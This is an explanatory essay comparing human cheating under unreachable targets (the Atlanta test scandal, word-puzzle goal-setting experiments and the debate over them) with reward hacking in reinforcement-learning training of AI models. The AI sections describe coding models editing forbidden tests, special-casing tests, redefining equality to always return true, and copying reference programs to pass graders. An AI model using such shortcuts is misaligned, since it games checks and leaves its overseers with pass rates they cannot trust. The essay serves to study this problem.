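# Unreachable goals and cheating: schools and workplaces compared with AI training

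## What is being compared: targets people miss and tasks a model often fails

People who cannot reach a target honestly sometimes fake the result, and AI models sometimes do something similar with tasks they cannot complete honestly. This similarity matters for AI training because common training methods concentrate on tasks that a model fails some or most of the time.

Damany Lewis taught mathematics at Parks Middle School in Atlanta, in a district with steep targets for improving test scores. As part of a wider cheating scandal in the city, he copied test booklets ahead of time and changed pupils' wrong answers (Education Week, 2014). *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding models tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so that no faithful solution could pass. OpenAI's GPT-5 still passed the tests for 76% of the tasks in one set.

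### Learning from scored attempts

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores come from a grader, which may be a program, another model or a person. For programming tasks, the grader is often a set of tests, which are short pieces of code that run the model's program on chosen inputs and compare the output with an expected answer.

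Taking a shortcut means satisfying the grader without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. Some of the models that Zhong and colleagues studied edited the tests, although the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the value needed to pass, or redefined the equality operator so that every comparison returned true.

A model can pass a task by taking a shortcut, so its pass rate can differ from its honest success rate. The pass rate is the share of attempts that the grader accepts, however the model achieved them. The honest success rate is the share of attempts that would succeed by doing the task as intended. Trainers get the pass rate from scoring, but to learn the honest success rate, someone has to check how the model passed, which is slow when people do it and unreliable when another model does. Zhong and colleagues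 avoided this problem by building tasks with an honest success rate of zero, so that the pass rate is the rate of cheating.

### Why trainers drop tasks that a model always fails or always passes

Many training methods have the model attempt the same task several times, say sixteen, and compare the attempts' scores. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method of this type, subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the spread of the scores. The result, called the attempt's advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces that attempt. Training makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

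If all sixteen attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and nothing indicates which attempt took a better approach. The same happens if all sixteen pass. A teacher who grades on a curve would have this problem with a class in which everyone got full marks, or everyone got zero, because the marks wouldn't rank anyone.

Such groups also waste computing time. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a recipe for training a model to write database queries, calls them "degenerate" because the model makes sixteen full attempts and learns nothing from them. The usual remedy is a difficulty filter, which keeps training tasks with a middling pass rate and drops those that the model always fails or always passes. *DAPO* (2025), a prominent variant of GRPO, uses a simple version that keeps drawing tasks until it has a full batch in which no task has a pass rate of exactly 0 or 1. *ReToolSQL*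 borrows this method and draws twelve candidate questions for every one it needs. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), this filtering contributes more than any other change to DAPO's gain in accuracy over GRPO.

A filter of this kind removes only the tasks that the model always passes or always fails, so the "middling" tasks it keeps include any that the model passes between one and fifteen times in sixteen tries. The rarely passed tasks require many attempts. By the calculation in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), a model that succeeds 10% of the time needs about ten attempts, on average, to produce both a pass and a fail. The selection also changes during training. In the *DAPO* runs, the number of tasks with a perfect pass rate kept growing, and the filter drops those tasks, leaving the ones that the model still sometimes fails.

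A task the model always fails or always passes teaches it nothing when the method learns only from contrasts between attempts and the grader marks each attempt only as pass or fail. Either condition can fail. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) compares methods that rely on contrasts with self-distillation, in which the model learns from a successful attempt as an example. In self-distillation, a group of sixteen attempts that all pass is still usable, and only groups with no success have to be discarded. The second condition fails in *LightningRL* (2026), where the reward combines accuracy with speed. Sixteen wrong answers can still differ in speed, so speed alone determines which of them training reinforces, and this often leads to reward hacking.

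### Reachable, just out of reach, impossible

A target is reachable if honest effort usually meets it. It is just out of reach if honest effort usually falls short but comes close, or succeeds now and then. It is impossible if no honest effort can meet it.

The middle case most resembles goal setting, the practice of giving someone a specific, difficult target instead of asking them to do their best. It is also where near misses happen, meaning results just short of the target. Models have near misses too. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. In their first training set-up, many kernels needed only a syntax fix to work, but the grader gave them zero, the same score it gave hopeless ones.

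Targets for people can change from one kind into another. If a school district or an employer bases each period's target on the last reported result, the target becomes a rising one. Success makes the next target harder, and a goal that began as reachable may become impossible without anyone intending it. The same target can also be of different kinds for different people. US federal law called for 100% of pupils to reach proficiency in reading and mathematics by 2014, as Business Insider's *Here's A Surprisingly Understandable Explanation For Why Some Teachers Help Students Cheat* recounts. Schools that started near the top faced a very different task from those near the bottom.

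For a model, an impossible task is one that no honest attempt can pass. Zhong and colleagues deliberately built such tasks in two ways. In the first, they changed a single expected answer, for example requiring 5 where the correct output was 4. In the second, they kept the correct test and added the altered one, which contradicted both the correct test and the instructions. For tasks drawn from real software projects, they ran every altered test against the known correct solution and against a submission that changed nothing, and they discarded the task if either one passed.

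A difficulty filter selects training tasks by their pass rate. It therefore keeps an impossible task that the model passes three times in sixteen by taking a shortcut, just as it keeps a hard task that the model solves three times in sixteen. If the model made only honest attempts, it would fail the impossible task every time, and the filter would remove that task.

### What "beyond ability" means from one study to the next

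The phrase "unreachable goals" covers several situations that are easy to confuse. In *ImpossibleBench*, the tests contradict the instructions, so no programmer or model could satisfy both, however skilled.

Baronio and colleagues meant a gap between one particular model and one set of tasks. Their small early model seldom wrote a correct kernel, and a larger one, QwQ-32B, did better on the same sort of problem. Whether most of the tasks were beyond even the larger model depends on how one counts successes. Before it was trained on kernels, QwQ-32B produced a correct kernel in 11% of runs on average, with eight rounds of revision per run. Given sixteen such runs per task, it produced at least one correct kernel for 56% of the tasks.

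In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) had models play text games in which a hidden solution file or a planted bug offered a way to cheat. Each game had five levels of difficulty. Wordle, a word-guessing game, became harder with fewer guesses allowed, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving stacked disks between pegs, became harder with more disks. A harder level is not necessarily out of reach for a given model.

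Lewis, by contrast, was complaining about circumstances that neither the teacher nor the pupils could change. The journalist Rachel Aviv told NPR that Lewis described feeling like part of a biological experiment in which nobody had controlled the variables. Many of the pupils were poor and hungry, and some saw violence on the way to school. The complaint does not show what the same pupils could have done under better circumstances.

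These differences affect what we can conclude from a finding. A contradictory test, unlike a task that is merely hard, gives a model some reason to treat the test as broken. The model may still pass the test because it infers that the user really wants it to. Zhong and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by telling the models to put the instructions first, and to stop and explain if a test looked wrong.

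### The argument from analogy

Two well-known maxims describe part of this problem. Campbell's law, which the American social psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the 1970s, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more it will attract corruption and distort the processes it is supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it at a conference in Sydney in 1975, and the standard printed source is Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. His later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes it as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. The version most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about British universities: "When a measure becomes a target,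 it ceases to be a good measure" (Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*).

Neither law refers to difficulty, so both give reason to expect trouble wherever a measure carries consequences, even if the target is easy. The comparison between people and AI training adds a claim about how much honest effort can achieve.

1. People cheat more when their honest effort falls short of a target.
2. A difficulty filter selects tasks on which a model's honest attempts often fall short.
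3. So training on filtered tasks should favour shortcuts.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that whatever makes people cheat in this position has some counterpart in the training of a model. Two quite different things might be what makes people cheat.

One possible explanation is psychological. People who are about to miss a target feel pressure, fear losing a job or a school, and are ashamed of failing in front of others. These feelings were common at Parks Middle School. Aviv told NPR that the principal wrote the test targets in marker on the classroom floors, and under the federal law a school that progressed too slowly faced penalties ranging from state monitoring to staff replacement and closure. If these feelings are what drive people to cheat, the argument applies to AI training only if something in a model has the same effect. That could be an actual emotion, or a habit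 of acting like people under pressure, learned from the human writing on which developers first train language models.

The other possible explanation is that people have the most to gain from cheating when honest work would gain them the least. A teacher whose pupils will meet the target anyway risks a career and gains nothing by changing their answers, but one whose pupils will fall just short could gain everything that depends on the target. That teacher may well also be afraid, but the incentive exists without fear, and the same incentive exists for anything that a score shapes.

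Baronio and colleagues explained their early trouble this way. Their small model began copying the reference program that came with each task, or wrapping it in a few lines of new code, instead of writing a kernel. Since the model produced so few correct kernels, the copies were probably the only attempts in their groups with a positive score, and training reinforced them disproportionately. Under the scoring rule the team settled on, a wrong kernel scores zero, and a correct one scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to the reference. A copy runs at about the reference's speed, so it scores roughly 1.3 unless a separate check catches it. That is a very large advantage if the other fifteen attempts in the group score zero, but if they were genuine kernels that ran faster, the copy would score below average and training would make it less likely. The team offered this as a diagnosis and did not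 test it experimentally, though they acted on it by switching to the larger model.

The two readings lead to different predictions. If pressure causes shortcuts, telling a model that it will be replaced if it fails should produce more of them, even with the scoring unchanged. If the payoff causes them, that warning should make little difference, and shortcuts should become rarer when honest attempts start to score equally well. The readings also place the cause at different times. Pressure acts while a person or model is deciding how to respond to a target. In reinforcement learning, the payoff acts after the attempt. A model may find a shortcut by accident, without anything resembling a motive, and the score then makes that shortcut more likely next time. *ImpossibleBench* measured finished models as they worked on a task, so its 76% is evidence about how models act when they face a target,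 and only indirectly about how rewards affected them during training.

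## The 2004 word-puzzle experiment: false reports after missed goals

In a school, it is hard to tell whether pressure or reward makes people cheat, because a teacher about to miss a target usually faces both. A laboratory experiment can partly separate the two. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) gave 154 undergraduates a word puzzle and let them mark their own work. Some students had no goal, some had a hard goal with no reward for reaching it, and some had the same goal plus $2 for each round they reached it.

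Until then, research on goal setting had dealt mostly with its benefits. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham had reviewed nearly 400 studies, which generally found that goal setting improves people's performance. Maurice Schweitzer of the Wharton business school told the school's publication, Knowledge at Wharton, that he was surprised to find almost nothing but benefits in this literature.

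### The puzzle and the goal

In each round, students had one minute to make as many English words as they could from seven letters, such as EASCKIY. A word needed at least two letters, could use each of the seven only once, and could not be a proper noun. Students played two practice rounds and then seven rounds that counted.

The researchers had first tried the puzzles on 70 other people. They set the goal at nine words a round, the 90th percentile of that pilot group's performance, so they could expect only about one student in ten to reach it. Students who had no goal averaged 5.46 valid words and made nine or more in 12% of rounds.

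Of the 154 students, 57 only had to do their best, 44 had the goal of nine words without a reward, and 53 had the same goal with the $2 reward. The instructions for the unpaid goal called it "difficult, but realistic" and said that many students had managed it in earlier studies. "Many" exaggerated what was only the top tenth, and it may have made falling short feel more like a personal failing.

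### How students could lie, and how the researchers could tell

After the last round, the students had at least 25 minutes to check their own words in Scrabble dictionaries. On a separate answer sheet, they ticked one of two boxes for each round to report whether they had made nine or more valid words. The do-your-best group filled in the same sheet, although nobody had given them a goal of nine words.

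The researchers designed the sessions to make lying feel safe. At least twenty people attended each session, nobody wrote their name on anything, and the experimenters left the room before the checking began. Students put their workbooks in one sealed box and their answer sheets in another. Those in the paid group started with an envelope of fourteen one-dollar bills, kept $2 for each round they had won, and returned the rest. Everyone else received $10 at the start, whatever their results.

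Students did not know that the researchers could match each workbook to its answer sheet. After the seven rounds that counted, each student played one more with a set of letters that nobody else had. These letters appeared on both documents, so the researchers could pair them and compare the claims with the actual words without learning who had written them.

### What the students reported

| | Do your best | Goal of nine, unpaid | Goal of nine, $2 a round |
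| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Average valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Rounds with nine or more valid words | 12.0% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| Rounds in which students claimed nine or more | 13.5% | 17.7% | 33.3% |
| Students who overstated at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims in rounds that ended at eight valid words | 4 of 27 (14.8%) | 10 of 29 (34.5%) | 16 of 33 (48.5%) |

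An employer who saw only the paid group's answer sheets would think these students had met the goal in a third of their rounds, when they had met it in about a quarter. This gap resembles the gap between a model's pass rate and its honest success rate.

The main measure was the share of missed rounds in which a student claimed success, since a student who always reached nine words had no opportunity to overstate. For example, a student who claimed success in two of six missed rounds scored 0.33. The average was 0.03 in the do-your-best group, 0.08 in the unpaid-goal group and 0.13 in the paid-goal group. The two goal groups together averaged 0.11, significantly more than the do-your-best group (p = 0.007).

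Most students never overstated their results, even in the paid group, where lying earned money and carried no risk. The goals mainly increased the number of students who lied. Those who lied made an average of 1.5 false claims in the do-your-best group, 1.4 with the unpaid goal and 2.25 with the paid one, but these differences were not significant.

### Lying or miscounting

Some false claims were surely mistakes. To estimate how many, Schweitzer and colleagues looked at the opposite error, in which students made nine words but reported fewer. Students gain nothing by underreporting, so carelessness is the only likely cause. If carelessness also explained the false claims, the two errors should be about equally common.

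*The Dark Side of Goal Setting* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2002), an earlier report of the same experiment, gives the average rates at which students falsely claimed or denied success. In the do-your-best group the two rates were similar: students claimed success in 2.6% of the rounds they missed and denied it in 3.5% of the rounds they won. Students with the unpaid goal claimed success in 8.4% of the rounds they missed and never denied it in rounds they won. For students with the paid goal, the rates were 13.3% and 2.5%. Leaving out every student who had ever denied a success barely changed the main results.

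This is good evidence that the goals did more than make people careless, but one innocent explanation remains possible. In the goal groups' workbooks, the first nine lines of each page were numbered and boxed. The researchers point out that this made counting easy, but a count of filled boxes includes invalid words. Students trying to reach nine may have filled the last boxes with doubtful words and then not looked them all up. The published results give only the number of valid words per group, so we can't check this. In practice, this may be close to lying, since a student can avoid looking up a word because it probably isn't in the dictionary.

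### Most of the lying happened close to the goal

Students fell short of the nine-word goal in about 900 rounds and falsely claimed to have reached it in 59 of them. Thirty of those false claims came from the 89 rounds that ended at eight words. Students therefore made false claims in about a third of the rounds they missed by one word, compared with less than 4% of the rounds they missed by more.

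The formal test of this near-miss effect compared rounds played by the same student. It covered the 22 people in the goal groups who had lied about at least one missed round and honestly reported at least one other. They averaged 7.46 valid words in the rounds they lied about and 5.00 in the missed rounds they reported honestly (p < 0.001). Of the 26 people in these groups who had made false claims, the test left out the four most consistent liars, who claimed success every time they missed and so had no honestly reported miss to compare.

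Twenty-two is a small number, but the difference was large and consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. Miscounting is a more serious worry, because hardly anyone would mistake three words for nine, so innocent errors also cluster just below the goal. Comparing the groups helps, because in rounds with eight words the share of false claims was 14.8% without a goal, 34.5% with the unpaid goal and 48.5% with the paid one. The researchers did not report a significance test for these percentages, and some students may have contributed more than one such round.

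The published averages imply nine false claims in the do-your-best group, 14 in the unpaid-goal group and 36 in the paid-goal group. Ten of the unpaid-goal group's 14 came in rounds that ended at eight words. In rounds that ended further from the goal, that group lied less than 2% of the time, about as rarely as the do-your-best group, while the paid-goal group lied about 8% of the time. Perhaps money makes people willing to tell larger lies, but this rests on twenty false claims, and a few students who lied repeatedly could account for many of them.

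### Why a near miss might tempt people more

One reason Schweitzer and colleagues had predicted the effect was that a small lie is easier to justify to oneself. They relied on *Stretching the Truth* (Schweitzer and Hsee, 2002), which describes four experiments in which people reported uncertain information that only they had. People exaggerated more when the information was vaguer, even when the incentives to exaggerate stayed the same. In *What lies beneath* (2013), Hilbig and Hessler later tested whether the size of the lie itself matters. In most earlier studies a bigger lie had also earned more, so people might have been avoiding large undeserved payments rather than large lies. They separated the two in an anonymous dice game with 765 people and found that people lied less often when the lie they needed was further from the truth.

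The other reason is that a narrow failure is harder to admit. Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, asked students about two travellers who share a car, get stuck in traffic and reach the airport 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his flight left on time, and the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Both men had expected to miss their flights, but 96% of the students thought the second would be more upset. Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that he can more easily imagine having caught the plane. A student who has found eight words can likewise imagine finding the ninth. This evidence is about how people expect others to feel. The word-puzzle experiment did not measure regret or guilt, so it cannot show which of the two reasons applied. The reasons may also be hard to separate. Nishioka (2018), in *Goal-setting and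 Unethical Behavior*, argues that imagining the success makes the lie easier to justify, because the lie then describes something that nearly happened.

A simple model makes the argument about justification precise. Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, who also found more cheating close to the target in a similar word game, suppose that a person cheats when

U(B) > G(c*)

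Here U(B) is how much the person values the bonus, c* is the number of words they would have to invent to reach the target, and G is the guilt from inventing that many. The bonus is the same for everyone who reaches the target, but guilt grows or stays the same with each invented word. A $2 bonus may therefore outweigh the guilt of inventing one word but not five.

In their 2002 report, Schweitzer and colleagues explained the near-miss effect differently, using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. According to the theory, people treat a goal as a reference point and feel any shortfall as a loss, and each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before. Going from eight words to nine is therefore worth more than going from three to four. But the only false claim available to a student with three words was nine or more, and erasing a six-word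 shortfall should be worth more than erasing a one-word shortfall. So prospect theory predicts the near-miss effect only if people are also more reluctant to tell bigger lies.

The pattern is hard to explain if people cheat only for the payoff. In the paid group, a false claim earned $2 whether the student had made eight words or two, so anyone who cared only about money would have claimed all seven rounds and kept the full $14. Students could also have taken extra money without making a false claim, but only one did, taking $9 instead of $8. These students also didn't face the pressure of a school like Parks, since no one would ever know that they had failed. Their behavior seems to have depended on how they would think of themselves.

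Guilt of this kind has no obvious counterpart in a grader that marks attempts only as pass or fail, because a shortcut earns the same score however far the model was from an honest solution. But in both settings, the reward jumps suddenly at the target. In Knowledge at Wharton, Schweitzer advised managers to avoid this jump, so that if selling 30 cars earns a trip to Hawaii, selling 29 earns something good too.

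### Money, and the goal without it

The experiment is weaker evidence about unpaid goals than about paid ones, though many people cite it as proof that goals cause cheating even when no money is involved. Ten of the 44 students with the unpaid goal overstated at least once, against six of the 57 who had no goal. The 2004 paper gives p = 0.048 for this difference, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but it used a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction and here halves the p-value. The 2002 report used a two-sided test for the same comparison, giving p = 0.096, and called the difference "marginally significant". A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction, but the significance of the result depends on that choice. The difference between the paid goal and no goal would be significant with either test. Chao and Larkin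 (2017), in *Goal-Based Systems and Cheating*, found that targets alone produced minimal cheating.

The researchers had also expected the paid goal to cause more lying than the unpaid one. Students with the paid goal did overstate more often, but the difference was not significant, either in the share of missed rounds (p = 0.17) or in the share of students who lied (p = 0.20). With 97 people in the two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect, so payment may increase lying, but this experiment did not establish that it does. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) nevertheless cites the experiment when it lists financial incentives among the things that make goals more likely to lead to cheating. Schweitzer also told Knowledge at Wharton that rewards would give unethical behaviour "an extra kick".

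Before the rounds that counted, students in the goal groups answered questions about how committed they were to the goal. The more committed students made more words, but those who lied were no more committed than those who didn't. If wanting to reach the goal drives people to lie, one would expect those who lied to have been more committed.

The goals did not significantly increase the number of words (p = 0.12). Schweitzer and colleagues attribute this to the one-minute limit, since goals work largely by making people persist, and researchers who allowed three minutes for similar puzzles did find a benefit. The short limit also made failure more likely. The experiment therefore shows a harm of goal setting in conditions that suppressed its main benefit, and managers can't use it to judge whether a goal is worthwhile overall. It also doesn't show what would happen where someone checks the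 results, and Schweitzer and colleagues say that goals may not increase cheating much in such places.

### Every goal was nine words

The experiment compared a hard goal with no goal, and near misses with far ones. No group had a goal of four words or of twenty, so it didn't compare hard goals with easy ones. The results fit two possibilities. An easier goal might cause just as much lying each time someone misses it, and less lying overall only because fewer people miss. Or hard goals might be worse in themselves, for instance because they seem unfair.

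The researchers assigned the goals at random but could not do the same for near misses. Students ended a round at eight words because they were good at the puzzle or because the letters were easy. In every group, students found an average of more than seven valid words with the letters OADMHUP and fewer than five with OASFKEV. Comparing each student's own rounds removes the differences between students, but not the differences between rounds.

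If the near-miss pattern held however high the goal, an impossible goal should produce less lying than one just out of reach. With a goal of thirty words instead of nine, everyone would fall far short and would have to tell a large lie to claim success. But nobody in this experiment had a goal of thirty words, and a student who did might have felt entitled to ignore it or lie about it.

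## Later goal-setting experiments and the dispute over their meaning

Experimenters have since compared hard goals with easy ones and decided at random who would narrowly miss a goal. Some have also varied how people earned their money.

### Easy goals, hard goals and several in a row

*The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* (Welsh and Ordóñez, 2014) compared hard goals with easy ones over several rounds. Lisa Ordóñez had also worked on the 2004 experiment. The participants were 159 undergraduates, according to Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers*. Some had a high goal in every round and some a low one. Others had rising goals, falling goals, or only an instruction to do their best.

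In the experiment described in the University of Notre Dame's *The Potential Danger of Lofty Goals*, students solved problems in five rounds, earned $1 for each goal they met, reported their own scores and threw their worksheets away. Researchers used codes on the worksheets to match them to the reports. Students whose goals were high throughout, or started high and then fell, misreported significantly more than the others. Quartz adds that the effect of high goals grew with the number of consecutive goals.

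This is some evidence that harder goals cause more cheating, though perhaps only because people miss them more often. To find out whether missing a hard goal also tempts people to cheat more than missing an easy one does, researchers would have to compare students who missed each kind of goal by the same margin.

The students with rising goals cheated less than those who started with high goals. This finding may not apply to the targets that some employers and school districts raise every year, because a false claim of success can make the next target harder. The experimenters had fixed the sequence of goals in advance, so a student's claim of success did not affect the next goal.

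Welsh and Ordóñez explain the cheating by depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply that effort uses up. Students filled in a survey about their depletion before each new round, and the depletion they reported statistically linked the goals to the cheating. The researchers did not assign depletion at random, so students who felt drained may have differed in other ways, such as being fed up with the task.

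Two other results weaken the depletion explanation. Welsh (2014), in *Extending the Self-Regulatory Model Linking High Goals and Unethical Behavior*, tested whether a single hard goal would deplete people and make them cheat, both on the task and in unrelated areas, and the results generally did not support this model. In 2016, 23 laboratories jointly repeated a standard depletion experiment with more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. Students given repeated hard goals may still cheat more, but depletion is a doubtful explanation.

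### Goals for learning

Nine words a round is an outcome goal because it specifies a result. A learning goal is to find good methods. *Learning versus performance goals* (Seijts and Latham, 2005) recommends learning goals for work that requires new knowledge or skill more than extra effort. In the word puzzle, a learning goal could be to find four ways of forming words, such as adding an ending to a word the student already has.

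Welsh, Bush and colleagues (2019), in *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side*, compared learning goals with outcome goals in laboratory and field studies. Learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance, and outcome goals did more harm when they were harder. The paper attributes the difference to prevention focus, which is how much people concentrate on avoiding bad outcomes rather than gaining good ones. A simpler reason may also apply. Someone with a learning goal is looking for methods and has no numerical target to miss narrowly, so they can't turn a failure into a success with a small lie.

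### Target pay, piece rates and tournaments

The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2003 that companies should stop paying people for reaching targets and instead pay them in proportion to their output. Cadsby and colleagues tested this with the word puzzle from 2004 and 158 business and economics students in Canada. Students on the piece rate earned 40 cents a word. Those with a target earned $3.60, the piece-rate pay for nine words, for each round in which they made at least nine. Those in a tournament earned $3.60 for each round in which they did at least as well as the 85th percentile of their session.

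Another student marked each workbook before its owner reported a score. The owner could then change the marks. This let the researchers distinguish students who overruled a correct mark from those who let someone else's mistake stand.

| | Piece rate | Target of nine | Tournament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 52 | 56 | 50 |
| Valid words over seven rounds | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| Words over-claimed per student | 1.52 | 4.34 | 1.58 |
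| Rounds with an over-claim, per student | 0.62 | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Students who over-claimed at least once | 17 (33%) | 30 (54%) | 16 (32%) |

Students with a target claimed nearly three times as many invalid words as those on the piece rate (p = 0.024). The published test statistic implies a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The target did not significantly increase the number of valid words.

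All three groups could earn more by lying, but the amount each lie paid differed. A student with eight words could gain $3.60 from one false word if there was a target, but only 40 cents at the piece rate. Cadsby and colleagues point out that theory alone does not guarantee Jensen's result. Someone who feels guilty about lying at all, but hardly guiltier about a bigger lie, might tell no lie for a bonus but a huge one at a piece rate, where every extra word pays. One student on the piece rate over-claimed 38 words, almost half of all the words that group over-claimed.

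The tournament also had a jump in pay, yet it caused no more cheating than the piece rate. Its students did not know what number they had to reach, and a false claim took the bonus from a fellow student instead of from the researchers. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

The study also ran only one session for each pay scheme, so anything unusual about a session would look like an effect of the pay. About a quarter of the words that students with a target deliberately over-claimed earned them nothing, for example because they already had nine. When the researchers counted only over-claims that could earn money, and only rounds in which a student could gain by cheating, students with a target over-claimed an average of 0.50 words a round, compared with 0.18 for students paid a piece rate. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

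Cheating can also increase without any target. In an online experiment reported in *Cheating in the workplace*, Vlassopoulos, Prowse and Gill found that random bonuses made workers cheat more but did not affect their productivity.

Nobody audited the students' claims in the word puzzle, but Cadsby and colleagues suggest that the best way to audit depends on the pay scheme. Under a piece rate, checking unusually high claims should catch the biggest lies. Someone lying to reach a target has no reason to claim much more than the target, so an employer would do better to check a random sample of everyone who says they reached it.

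### Near misses, observed and assigned

Students with a target were again more likely to cheat when they came close to it. In the analysis by Cadsby and colleagues, each additional word a student fell short cut the odds of a false claim by about 77% (p = 0.01). The odds for a student three words short were therefore about a twentieth of those for a student one word short.

Miscounting is a smaller worry here than in the 2004 experiment. When Cadsby and colleagues left out the rounds in which the marker wrongly credited a student with nine words, the effect became stronger, and each word of distance cut the odds by about 85%. The remaining students saw a correct mark below nine and reported nine or more anyway.

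However, better players come close to the target more often, and Vlassopoulos and colleagues found that more productive workers behave more dishonestly. Some of the apparent effect of near misses could therefore come from differences between the people who have them and those who don't. The 2004 comparison of each student's own rounds avoids this problem, but it covered only 22 people.

Nishioka decided at random which students would narrowly miss a target. The students played the manager of a toy factory, assigned four workers to four jobs, and watched a graph of the factory's output grow towards a target of 100 boxes. They believed the result depended on their decisions, but the graph always ended at either 95.5 or 75 boxes. The graph then disappeared, and the students reported the number of boxes on a slider.

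In the first study, of 121 students, those who had narrowly missed the target exaggerated more, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). The second study, of 281 students, gave those who reached the target a chance to win $50 and found no sign of a difference (p = 0.93).

These results are weaker evidence against the near-miss effect than they look, because Nishioka measured the average size of the exaggeration. If every student at 95.5 boxes had claimed exactly 100, their average exaggeration would have been 4.5 boxes. Students at 75 boxes would have had the same average if only 18% of them had claimed 100 and the rest had reported honestly. Two groups could therefore have similar averages even if far more people lied in one than in the other. Students could also reasonably have assumed that the computer had recorded the true result, and some may have misread the graph.

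In the first study, exaggeration seemed to depend on whether output had grown steadily or slowed towards the end. Students who narrowly missed after steady growth exaggerated most, by 4.44 boxes on average. In the second study, students in the same position exaggerated least, even though they now had a chance of winning money. Their average was 0.18 boxes, so few of them can have falsely claimed to reach 100. Nishioka suggests that watching progress over time may have made the final shortfall less noticeable than it was in the word puzzle.

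### Commitment and excuses

Most of these experiments treat cheating as a way to get money or the satisfaction of success. Welsh, Baer and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated to disengage*, argue that high goals also change how people judge what they are doing. They used three field and laboratory studies to build a model in which a high goal leads to moral disengagement, which leads to unethical behaviour. Moral disengagement is reasoning that makes a wrong act seem acceptable, such as telling oneself that everyone does it.

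In this model, the effect depends on how committed people are to the goal. That fits poorly with the 2004 experiment, where students who lied were no more committed than those who did not. But only 26 students with a goal lied, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of commitment.

*Immoral goals*, a review by Ordóñez and Welsh (2015), lists four possible causes of cheating under hard goals: moral disengagement, lower moral awareness, weaker self-control and greater risk-taking. If moral disengagement is the main cause, the jump in pay for reaching a goal is only part of the problem, because a hard goal would also make people less able to see a false report as a lie.

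### The argument over *Goals Gone Wild*

In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez and colleagues compared goal setting to a prescription drug that works but has serious side effects, and wrote a warning label of ten questions for managers. They described cheating as "a systematic result of setting specific, challenging goals" rather than just the work of a few bad employees. Much of their evidence came from business scandals. In the early 1990s, for example, car-repair staff at the retailer Sears were given a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they overcharged customers and made unnecessary repairs. Employees of the disk-drive maker MiniScribe shipped bricks to meet a shipping target.

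Locke and Latham (2009), the two researchers who had made goal setting popular, replied in *Has goal setting gone wild, or have its attackers abandoned good scholarship?*. They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and, as CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* reported, told them to stop acting as "reporters with an axe to grind". The complaint about anecdotes has some merit, because the Sears case cannot show what the same staff would have done without a quota, and a collection of scandals leaves out the companies whose employees met hard goals honestly.

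Locke and Latham accepted that the 2004 experiment had linked goals to cheating, but asked whether the finding was typical. Their critics, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009). They conceded that it was not typical, and argued that the usual experiment on goals gives people no opportunity to cheat. This is a good explanation of why so few studies had found cheating, but it is not evidence that the others would have found it if people had been able to cheat. The critics themselves called this an empirical question.

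They defended their use of anecdotes by comparing goals to Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck kept selling after early reports of heart attacks. They argued that such reports are a reason for caution and further research, but not proof that a drug causes harm. The comparison supports their call for research better than their use of the word "systematic", because Merck withdrew the drug only after a controlled trial.

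The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Locke and Latham said they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals. In earlier work they had recommended control systems, chief executives who set an ethical example, and dismissal for employees who cheat. Ordóñez and colleagues replied that most of the proposed solutions were untested. The word-puzzle experiments can't show whether these solutions work, because they deliberately left out checking and punishment. The exchange continued in the same issue with Latham and Locke's *Science and Ethics* (2009), on what should count as evidence against goal setting.

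Later experiments partly support the critics, since people cheated more with hard goals or target pay when they had the opportunity. But Ordóñez and colleagues had also asked for studies by independent researchers on many continents. Welsh, whose dissertation Ordóñez supervised, worked on every later study described here that compared hard goals with easy ones. Cadsby and colleagues were independent, but their experiment had no group without performance pay, so it did not repeat the main comparison of 2004.

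### Fabricated data in research on dishonesty

Journals have retracted several well-known papers on dishonesty because of fabricated or suspect data. In 2021 *PNAS* retracted a 2012 paper, *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*, which had reported that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in. The blog Data Colada had shown that car-mileage figures in one of the paper's experiments were fabricated. In 2023 *Psychological Science* retracted *Evil Genius?* (2014), on dishonesty and creativity, and *The Moral Virtue of Authenticity* (2015).

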